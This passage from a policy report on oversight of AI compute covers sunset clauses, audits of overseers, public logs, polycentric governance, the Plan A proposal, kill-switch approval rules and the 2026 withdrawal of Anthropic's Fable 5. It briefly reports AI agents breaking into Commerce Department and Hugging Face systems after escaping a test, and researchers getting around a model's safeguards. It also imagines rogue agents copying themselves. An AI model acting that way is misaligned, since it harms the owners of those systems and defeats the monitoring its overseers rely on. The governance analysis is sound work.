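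By June 2015 the programme was public, and Section 215's expiry deadline helped its opponents a lot. They only had to block renewal until the Senate's leader, who wanted to keep the section unchanged, gave way. Without the deadline, they would have had to pass a new law over his objections.

Section 215 expired in 2020 partly by accident. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House never held a final vote. The agencies lost less than they would have in 2015, because the NSA had already shut down what remained of the phone records programme. The FBI could also keep using the expired power in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

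### What did Congress do with Section 702 in 2026?

In April, legislators from both parties insisted on a rule that the FBI must get a warrant before reading Americans' messages, and Congress agreed only on a ten-day extension of the FISA surveillance power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the warrant rule, welcomed the extension in *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). Later that month the House passed a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate. Bullis (2026) reports in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* that seven Republican senators voted to block debate on a deal between the parties.

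The House then rejected a short extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), 19 Republicans and all but seven House Democrats voted against the extension.

Many of them voted for reasons unrelated to surveillance rules. Thomas Massie and other privacy-minded Republicans wanted the warrant requirement, but Democrats were protesting against Trump's choice of a temporary intelligence chief. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. Similarly, in Texas in 2017, the lieutenant governor held up a bill to extend the state's medical licensing board to force a special session on unrelated laws. A sunset gives anyone who can block a renewal leverage to make demands, including unrelated ones.

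The lapse also changed little. Before it, the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. But in March the surveillance court had approved the programme's rules for another year, and the government relied on that approval to keep collecting messages. No court has yet ruled on whether it may. By mid-July, Roll Call found legislators in no hurry to act, partly because the collection was continuing, so reformers had lost most of their leverage despite winning the vote.

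In November, supporters of the programme tried to renew it before the new Congress takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put the extension into the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, among those pushing for renewal.

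### What makes a sunset bite?

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often security powers with expiry dates end or change. Individual cases differ. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until permanent powers took effect after 2000. Canada's Parliament let two anti-terrorism powers expire in 2007 and restored them in 2013.

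There is more evidence about ordinary agencies. Texas has reviewed its agencies under a sunset law since 1977, and roughly four in five have survived. The survivors usually have to change, though, because a permanent commission studies each agency beforehand and the renewal bill contains the commission's recommendations.

That suggests making a report a condition of renewal. The law could require a compute agency to publish, six months before its powers expire, how many licences it refused, how often it read a full usage log, and how it interprets its mandate. An outside body should write at least part of the report. If the report were late, the powers would end on the original date and legislators could not vote to extend them. A later legislature could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

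The vote to renew a power should be separate from other legislation. Congress put the 2009 extension of Section 215 into a defence spending bill, the 2019 one into a temporary budget, and the 2023 extension of Section 702 into the annual defence bill. To vote against the extensions, legislators would have had to vote against soldiers' pay or risk a government shutdown.

Nothing should automatically extend an overseer's power past its expiry date. A court approval with a later end date can keep a programme going after its law has expired, as with Section 702. An agency needs some time to close its open cases, but 60 days would probably be enough, and it could be barred from starting new ones in that time.

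Even a well-designed sunset clause takes effect only every few years. An agency that broke the rules in the first month could go unnoticed until the next report, and it would be caught then only if someone had been able to look at its records.

### What must an auditor of the overseer see?

An auditor who reads only the agency's written procedures will learn what the staff are supposed to do. To find out what they actually did, the auditor needs four kinds of record:

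- **Queries.** Every search of customer data, with the official's name, the stated reason and the result. The auditor can compare the total with the cloud providers' own counts.
- **Licence decisions.** Refusals and delays as well as approvals. If most applicants wait 9 days and newspapers wait 60, the agency has some explaining to do even if it never refused one.
- **Key use.** A count kept inside the device that holds the signing key. If the device has made 10,412 signatures and the register lists 10,411 decisions, someone has signed something in secret.
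- **Software versions.** The hash and source code of every release, for the agency's own systems as well as the chips, so that the auditor can rebuild the program and confirm that it is the one in use.

The software record matters because an auditor working only from the search log could not have found the FBI's unlogged filter. Reading the code, or watching an agent work, might have revealed it.

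An auditor with this much access is also an attractive target for spies. It would be sensible to let auditors read the records only inside the agency's building, with customers' names replaced by codes until the auditor has a reason to ask for a name.

### How can a public log expose a secret order?

A log that chains its hashes exposes edits, but checking one entry requires downloading every later one. An append-only public log usually arranges the hashes in a tree instead. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root.

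In a log of a million entries, a chip can confirm that one entry is present using only 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. It combines the entry's hash with each of the 20 in turn and checks that the result matches the published root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged, so the operator can add entries but can't remove them.

The log becomes an effective restraint if chips reject any order that isn't in it. An agency that wanted to shut down a newspaper's chips quietly would have to publish the order first, because the chips would carry it out only if it came with the 20 hashes and a valid root. The agency might still try to show the newspaper's chips a private version of the log and show everyone else a version without the order. To prevent this, the chips could also require signatures on the root from several outside witnesses,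 who compare the logs they have seen and sign only if the new log extends the last one. Checking all this on the chip would probably need something like FlexHEG's guarantee processor, since Petrie's security blocks are very small.

Web browsers already use such logs to watch the companies that issue certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Staff at Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created it during a test. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's next count was 164 certificates for existing websites plus 2,458 for names that nobody had registered. The public logs let Google discover the mistake by Symantec's staff and show that the company's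 audit of itself was badly incomplete.

A log can't record something the agency fails to do, such as renewing the newspaper's licence. Applicants would therefore need to enter their own requests, so that everyone could see when one had gone unanswered for two months. Some entries have to stay confidential for a while. For these, the agency could first publish only a hash of the entry combined with a random number, so that nobody could guess the contents, and reveal the entry six months later.

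### How much confidence can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more and can be more confident in their conclusions.

A level 1 audit lasts a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of a model from outside, read its written reasoning and turn off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also see safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents and some of the training data, and they interview staff. A level 2 audit takes months or longer and covers the company's practices more broadly. The auditors get partial access to a system's inner workings, unredacted safety arguments and some continuous monitoring.

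The highest level is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues judge that it is not yet feasible. An auditor would have to be sure that the company had shown the real model and complete records, and had no other large cluster elsewhere. Checking this would mostly require tools for proving facts about training runs and finding undeclared compute, which are still unfinished.

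The levels would transfer fairly well to an agency. Level 1 might involve a month of reading procedures and checking 300 randomly chosen licence decisions, while level 2 might add access to the agency's secret legal opinions and a live feed from its signing device. But a captured agency will try to deceive its auditors, so the most important level for operator capture is the one that can withstand deception, which nobody can yet provide. Public logs help because the chips enforce them whether or not the agency cooperates.

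### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors tend to be lenient with whoever hires them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

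A compute agency could have a similar arrangement. A court or legislature could draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, pay it from a small levy on data-centre chips, and have a different firm repeat part of the audit. The agency would have no say in the choice and could not offer the auditor consulting contracts.

The usual alternative in the United States is an inspector general, an auditor who works inside a federal agency but also reports to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That makes an inspector general a weak check on an agency the president wants to misuse.

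### Does the White House accord leave audits to company boards?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the commitment hands audits to the companies' own boards.

The agreement quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* commits each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" for a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

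Outsiders carry out one of the audits, but the company chooses them, presumably pays them, and gets the results. As Görgen points out, no public authority receives the reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. The companies will also meet regularly to write the safety standards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. The accord has nothing like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements.

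Even weakly independent auditors may be worth having. OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had got into US Commerce Department websites in mid-2026, but researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found out. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord itself acknowledges that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws".

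Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Some auditors may therefore start work before the companies agree on the standards to audit against.

Like most proposals for AI audits, the accord covers developers but not their overseers. *Frontier AI Auditing* and the outside tests in Amodei's plan also focus on companies. Existing international bodies aren't very good models. The International Atomic Energy Agency's external auditor is the national audit office of a member state, and it mainly examines the agency's accounts and management, which wouldn't reveal whether inspectors were harsher on some countries than others.

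Nvidia has promised an independent audit of the controls on its AI models. But it is also an operator, since its Fleet Intelligence software tracks chips in other companies' data centres, and none of the accord's commitments require an auditor to check what Nvidia does with the chips' locations.

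## Would several overlapping overseers be harder to capture than one?

An outside auditor could watch Nvidia, but someone could capture the auditor too, and then whoever audits the auditor. Polycentric governance is meant to solve this problem by giving power to several decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. If one abuses its power, another can expose or undo the abuse.

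The theory began as an argument about cities. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, defended the patchwork of cities, counties and special districts around places like Los Angeles against reformers who wanted to merge them into one regional government, which the paper called "Gargantua". It argued that different services need governments of different sizes, since a neighbourhood can run a playground but can't control smog. A small city can also buy services from a larger government, as the new suburb of Lakewood did when it bought its policing from Los Angeles County.

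Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) thought that how well overlapping governments work together depends on whether they compete, make contracts with one another and have some central way to settle conflicts. People who cite their theory against central authority tend to forget the last condition.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the idea by studying policing in 80 US metropolitan areas, as she describes in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). Areas with many separate forces for patrols and other direct services were more efficient, and so were areas with only a few crime laboratories and radio centres. Similarly, several compute overseers might do better to share one laboratory for examining suspicious chips.

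### How Los Angeles divided its groundwater

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines how people share fisheries, pastures and water without exhausting them. One of her cases is West Basin, an aquifer under the coastal suburbs of Los Angeles. By the 1940s hundreds of cities, water companies and industrial plants were pumping out much more water than nature replaced, and seawater was seeping in. A company that cut back alone would mostly have left more water for its neighbours.

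In 1945 some of the pumpers sued the rest. The court asked a state agency to find out how much each pumper was taking, and in a 1952 draft report the agency recommended cutting the total by about two-thirds, to 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The pumpers were appalled and negotiated a smaller cut, which took effect in 1955 once the holders of about four-fifths of the water rights had signed. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and kept pumping. In 1961 the court limited all the pumpers, including Hawthorne, to a total of about 64,000 acre-feet.

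A state official called the watermaster monitored the pumping and published each user's total every year, so every company knew how much its neighbours pumped and that they could see its own total. A separate water district taxed pumping and used the money to refill the aquifer, so no single body controlled the whole system.

Ostrom compared cases like this with failed ones and found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share. Six of them matter most for compute.

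| Principle | In West Basin | For compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | A list of pumpers and their rights | A register of large clusters, with small ones exempt |
| Rule-making by those affected | The pumpers negotiated the cut | Developers, customers and smaller states get a say in thresholds |
| Accountable monitors | The watermaster reported to the court and the pumpers | Inspectors publish their own actions and can lose their jobs |
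| Graduated sanctions | A pumper slightly over its limit pumped less the next year | A warning or a fine comes long before a shutdown |
| Cheap dispute resolution | After a costly first case, one court stayed available | A tribunal hears small customers without a full lawsuit |
| Nested levels | Companies, basin, district, state | Data centre, country, treaty |

Ostrom's 2010 article cites a review of more than 90 later studies, about two-thirds of which confirmed that lasting systems have most of the features and failed ones don't. This is decent evidence, although causation may partly run the other way, since people who already trust each other agree on rules more easily.

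### Do chips behave like groundwater?

The users Ostrom studied were often neighbours who expected to share an immovable resource, such as an aquifer, for decades. A developer, however, can move its work to a data centre in another country within days.

The bigger difference is who controls the supply. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The US government can also pressure the few firms that design and make advanced chips. West Basin would have been very different if one pumper had owned three-quarters of the wells and could have stopped the others from buying pumps.

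Ostrom knew that a powerful outsider could ruin a local system. Another of her eight principles is that governments must respect users' right to organise, and she rated some fisheries in Nova Scotia as fragile because Canadian officials ignored the fishers' own rules. But her principles deal much more with stopping users from cheating than with restraining a government that wants to abuse its position.

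### Who can check whom?

The table lists eight holders of power over compute. One checks another if it can stop, punish or undo a misuse of that power.

| Holder | Power over compute | Can check | Can hardly check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US agencies | Export licences, orders to withdraw models | Chipmakers, cloud providers, China, the Commission, US states in part | Courts, insurers |
| European Commission | Model evaluations, fines, competition law | Chipmakers and cloud providers that sell in Europe | US agencies, China, US states, insurers, courts |
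| China's government | Chip imports, its own data centres, rare-earth exports | US agencies, the Commission, chipmakers | Foreign cloud providers, US states, insurers, foreign courts |
| US states | Safety laws, data-centre permits, insurance rules | Cloud providers, insurers, US agencies by suing them | Chipmakers, the Commission, China, courts |
| Chipmakers | Chip design, firmware, signing keys | Cloud providers, which need their chips | Everyone else |
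| Cloud providers | Access to rented chips, usage records | Chipmakers, by designing their own chips | Everyone else |
| Insurers | Price and terms of cover | Cloud providers and, to some extent, chipmakers | Everyone else |
| US and EU courts | Injunctions and damages | Their own authorities, companies and insurers | China and each other's governments |

China and the United States are the only two governments that can clearly hurt each other. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. China announced much tighter controls on rare earths in October, and in November Washington suspended its new rule for a year. This checked an American agency, but it would have worked just as well whether the rule was good or bad.

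Rivals also have a reason to look for hidden powers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, and within days Nvidia publicly denied that they did. Whatever Beijing's motives, its search for an American off-switch would also benefit third parties, such as a newspaper in Malaysia.

The Commission is a weaker check on the US government. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to obey renewed US sanctions on Iran, but most of the large ones left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. Cloud providers are even more exposed to US pressure. After the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft says it never cut off the court itself.

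Insurers can require a data centre to accept an audit as a condition of cover, but they can do little to restrain a government. American courts can restrain one, though less easily when the dispute is about export controls. So eight holders of power are not eight independent overseers. Someone Washington has singled out can realistically hope for help from American courts, some US states and perhaps China.

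### When does overlap make abuse more likely?

If any one of five overseers can shut down a newspaper's chips, adding a sixth makes the newspaper less safe. Shutting down chips should therefore require several overseers' approval, as with signing keys, but any one overseer should be able to investigate, publish its findings or restore service.

When there are several overseers, companies may choose the weakest. In 2007 Countrywide, a large US mortgage lender, changed its legal status to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient agency that depended on fees from the companies it supervised. The same office also supervised AIG, an insurer that its London derivatives unit nearly destroyed in 2008. State regulators watched AIG's insurance businesses, but nobody with enough expertise was watching the derivatives. A developer could exploit similar gaps by training a model in one country,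 running it in another and telling each country's regulator that the other was in charge.

Several overseers may also demand the same data. If five agencies each keep a copy of a developer's usage log, and each has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 23%. This risk is another reason to leave the log with the cloud provider.

Overseers can also help each other evade rules. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ, the UK's electronic spying agency, had unlawfully received communications collected by the NSA, because the safeguards had been secret. A compute agency that couldn't lawfully search its own citizens' records might ask a friendly agency abroad to do it. Two overseers that help each other in this way may well be worse than one, since each can blame the other.

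### The case for a central body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out both sides in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make it harder to shop around for a friendly forum. It could also coordinate policies that would otherwise conflict. Their best example is HFCs, a group of gases that don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs while climate negotiators were trying to reduce them. Governments only resolved the conflict in 2016.

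Cihon and his co-authors also expect a central body to be slow and brittle, and to have trouble combining strict rules with wide membership. They conclude that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would find it hard to replace. That seems right for compute, where a captured central body might hold every signing key.

Existing international arrangements are much looser. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a compromise in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries' regulators instead of inspecting companies itself, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would discourage companies from moving to the weakest regulator without giving the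 organisation any control over chips. The scheme would do little to protect people whose own government turned on them after its regulator was certified.

### Who would run Plan A?

The most detailed recent plan also avoids a world regulator. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a deal between the US and China, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify the results, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

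The two governments would still control the chip supply together. They would tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and they would send inspectors to the factories. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips would go to data centres that both sides audit. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo suggested that Singapore and Switzerland might also send auditors, which would make collusion harder.

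Plan A is meant to spread power mainly by making AI research public. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies keep their research data centres, and US and Chinese monitors ensure that the machines log everything. Almost all the algorithms, code and experiments become public, but the finished models and much of the training data don't. Companies in other countries can then catch up. Kokotajlo calls several leading companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen" because the government could nationalise them all, so he thinks it matters that companies elsewhere can compete.

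Publication would also restrain the regulators. If officials punished one company and spared a rival doing the same thing, outsiders could compare the companies' logs. This works much like the watermaster's annual list and is the plan's best protection against operator capture. The main weakness, acknowledged in the transparency plan, is that the American and Chinese governments could collude to keep something secret. Full publication may also be politically impossible. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

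### What happens when Washington and Beijing disagree?

Plan A says little about settling disputes. In one example set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. In general, a practice ends everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

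*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to replace this sort of bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. A reply from the plan's side says that its authors debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that even a loose arrangement is better than none. That is probably true, but by the standard of 1961, a way to settle conflicts between overlapping authorities is essential.

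Plan A would let each government make very large threats against the other. It relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government holds kill switches for the other's new data centres. As a cruder backup, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Either government could act alone, deterred only by fear of retaliation. A critic points out in the comments that a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's compute.

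Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A gives states tools for repression and is better at catching countries that break the deal than at preventing abuse by governments. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its proposal "the polycentric, competitive version of AI governance". It argues that the US government can already see into data centres, block models with export controls and take over companies under emergency law, whereas Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see more.

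The reply is right about existing powers but underrates the new ones. One reader of the critical essay observes that officials now generally have to make a company hand over users' conversations, while Plan A would give them access through the hardware. The plan does allow some AI use without stored records, but according to the critic, it caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide and other use at 100 billion. At those caps, about a millionth of the compute would be fully private. The plan's defender says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so increasing that share seems an easy improvement.

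Plan A is also not very polycentric, because two governments would hold all the decisive powers. Another reader argues that the people carrying out such a plan could always agree on a version that gives them more power, for instance by dropping the privacy rules. The defender answers that a group of governments is still "way less bad" than a single dictator. The question of who would restrain the American side is not fully settled, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists US domestic governance among the topics that need more work.

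### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that the two governments would keep each other in check. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the deal slows software while chips keep accumulating, with compute growing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites Plan A's estimate that ten times more compute makes AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a race to superintelligence would therefore run 25 times faster than it would without the extra chips. If it collapsed in 2040, the race would run about 600 times faster. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo guessed a factor of three instead of five, which would still make the race about 80 times faster in 2040.

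The governments are supposed to prevent such a race by destroying a cheat's data centres, but Davidson thinks they might not go through with it. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would, under Plan A, stop each side from punishing a cheat. Suppose the US breaks the deal in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both countries also keep older chips in protected storage, in proportion to their shares before the deal, 80% and 8%. If China destroyed the American data centres and lost its own in return, the American advantage would grow from roughly two to one to ten to one, so China might well prefer to race.

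A third power wouldn't necessarily help. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The US could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together. This is a good reason not to assume that more overseers always mean more restraint, although it applies more to military threats than to inspections, where a European auditor could only add information.

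Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms. If the deal then failed and China won the race, he thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. He still believes the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of that outcome.

He leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, which is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Governments could later switch to adding compute, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that their economies already depended on. A freeze would also leave less compute for anyone to seize or hold hostage. But it would preserve the distribution of ownership that decentralists already object to, because by Plan A's figures the United States would start with 80% of the chips.

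## Can oversight with many checks act fast enough in an emergency?

Each additional party that must approve an order makes the order harder to abuse but slower to give. Governments could spend months negotiating a freeze on chip building without much harm. But an AI system that is breaking into computers might do lasting damage before a second government has read the request for approval.

### How long do five signatures take?

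Suppose five keyholders are on call, and each has a 90% chance of answering a request within an hour, whatever the others do. The chance that all five answer in the first hour is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A three-of-five rule is far more reliable, because two keyholders can be asleep:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

The table extends this to later hours, assuming that a keyholder who hasn't answered yet has a 90% chance of doing so in each new hour.

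| Rule | Enough answers within 1 hour | Within 2 hours | Within 3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 99.999% | Almost 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

So requiring all five adds about two hours. That hardly matters for a training run. The start-up in the earlier example needs 146 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would complete less than 0.1% of the run during a three-hour delay, and only about 5% during a week of court hearings. But if rogue AI agents are copying themselves to new servers and doubling in number every hour, a three-hour delay leaves eight times as many copies to find.

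The table is probably optimistic. If a holiday or a cyberattack cuts each keyholder's chance of answering within the first hour to 50%, a three-of-five rule succeeds in that hour only half the time and a five-of-five rule only 3% of the time. Keyholders also have to understand the evidence, which may take much longer than signing. They could save time by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a stop.

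### What would an authority have to stop?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then set itself a rule that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test.

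According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. With that much warning, even a five-of-five rule would probably have been fast enough. But this is one incident, judged with hindsight, and OpenAI wants to fully automate shutdown for severe cases.

A government would need broader abilities than a company stopping its own software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three: restricting training, restricting inference (running finished models) and restricting post-training (further training that adapts a model). Which one matters depends on how late the government acts. If a dangerous model already exists, a FLOP limit on new training runs won't stop people from using it.

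For any of these, officials must know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or imposing controls on whole data centres, including kill switches. They give hardware-enabled mechanisms such as FlexHEG their lowest readiness grade, which is for technologies without a working prototype. They conclude that governments must build the infrastructure before they need it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that a pause also needs legal authority and would probably collapse without all three of hardware controls, tracking and law.

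In an emergency next month, officials would telephone data centres rather than withhold signatures from chips. An up-to-date list of large clusters, with a phone number for each, might save more time than removing an approver.

### How the US government withdrew two models in a day

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and on Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials.

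Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day's events. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and roughly a day after Amazon's warning.

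The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

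The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from every country. The letter also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The larger doubt is whether a customer who types a question and gets an answer has received an export, since the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought a ban on all foreign access would be hard to justify unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

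Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call.

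The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The letter gave no explanation for the restrictions, which were to last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence he had, whether he had skipped a notice process that the statute requires, and who would decide when the models could return.

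### Was there an emergency?

Outsiders still can't tell how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. It added that Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability in one case, but that every model it tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. But she got the report from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. A published government evaluation would have helped settle the matter.

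The conditions for lifting the ban were also unclear, and the department that had imposed it alone decided when to end it. On 12 June an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could do little about that. Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing progress in daily talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

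Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to organisations the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and significant compute for testing. It had worked with government testers for almost two years and might have offered some of this anyway, but it was negotiating while its best products were switched off.

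*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an essay by an export lawyer, gives the government's case for stopping the export first and arguing about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act on a Friday evening without a hearing, but not to impose a ban with no end date. Fable would have gone offline just as quickly if Lutnick had needed to give written reasons that night and see a judge within a week. A second signature might have added an hour to a day that officials had mostly spent in talks. Those checks would have mattered over the following 18 days.

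The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An auditor who counted only formal orders would find those sent to Anthropic but miss the request to OpenAI.

### A short pause that ends by itself

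One compromise is to let any one of the five keyholders stop the chips for 24 hours. The chips then restart unless three of the five confirm the pause. With the earlier figures, the chance that at least one keyholder is available within the hour is 99.999%.

Abuse also becomes easier. Under the earlier assumptions about corruption, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five keyholders could order a pause for bad reasons. One corrupt keyholder could keep the chips off for only a day, but five taking turns could keep them off for most of a week. The chips should therefore reject a second unconfirmed pause order within, say, a month, whoever signs it.

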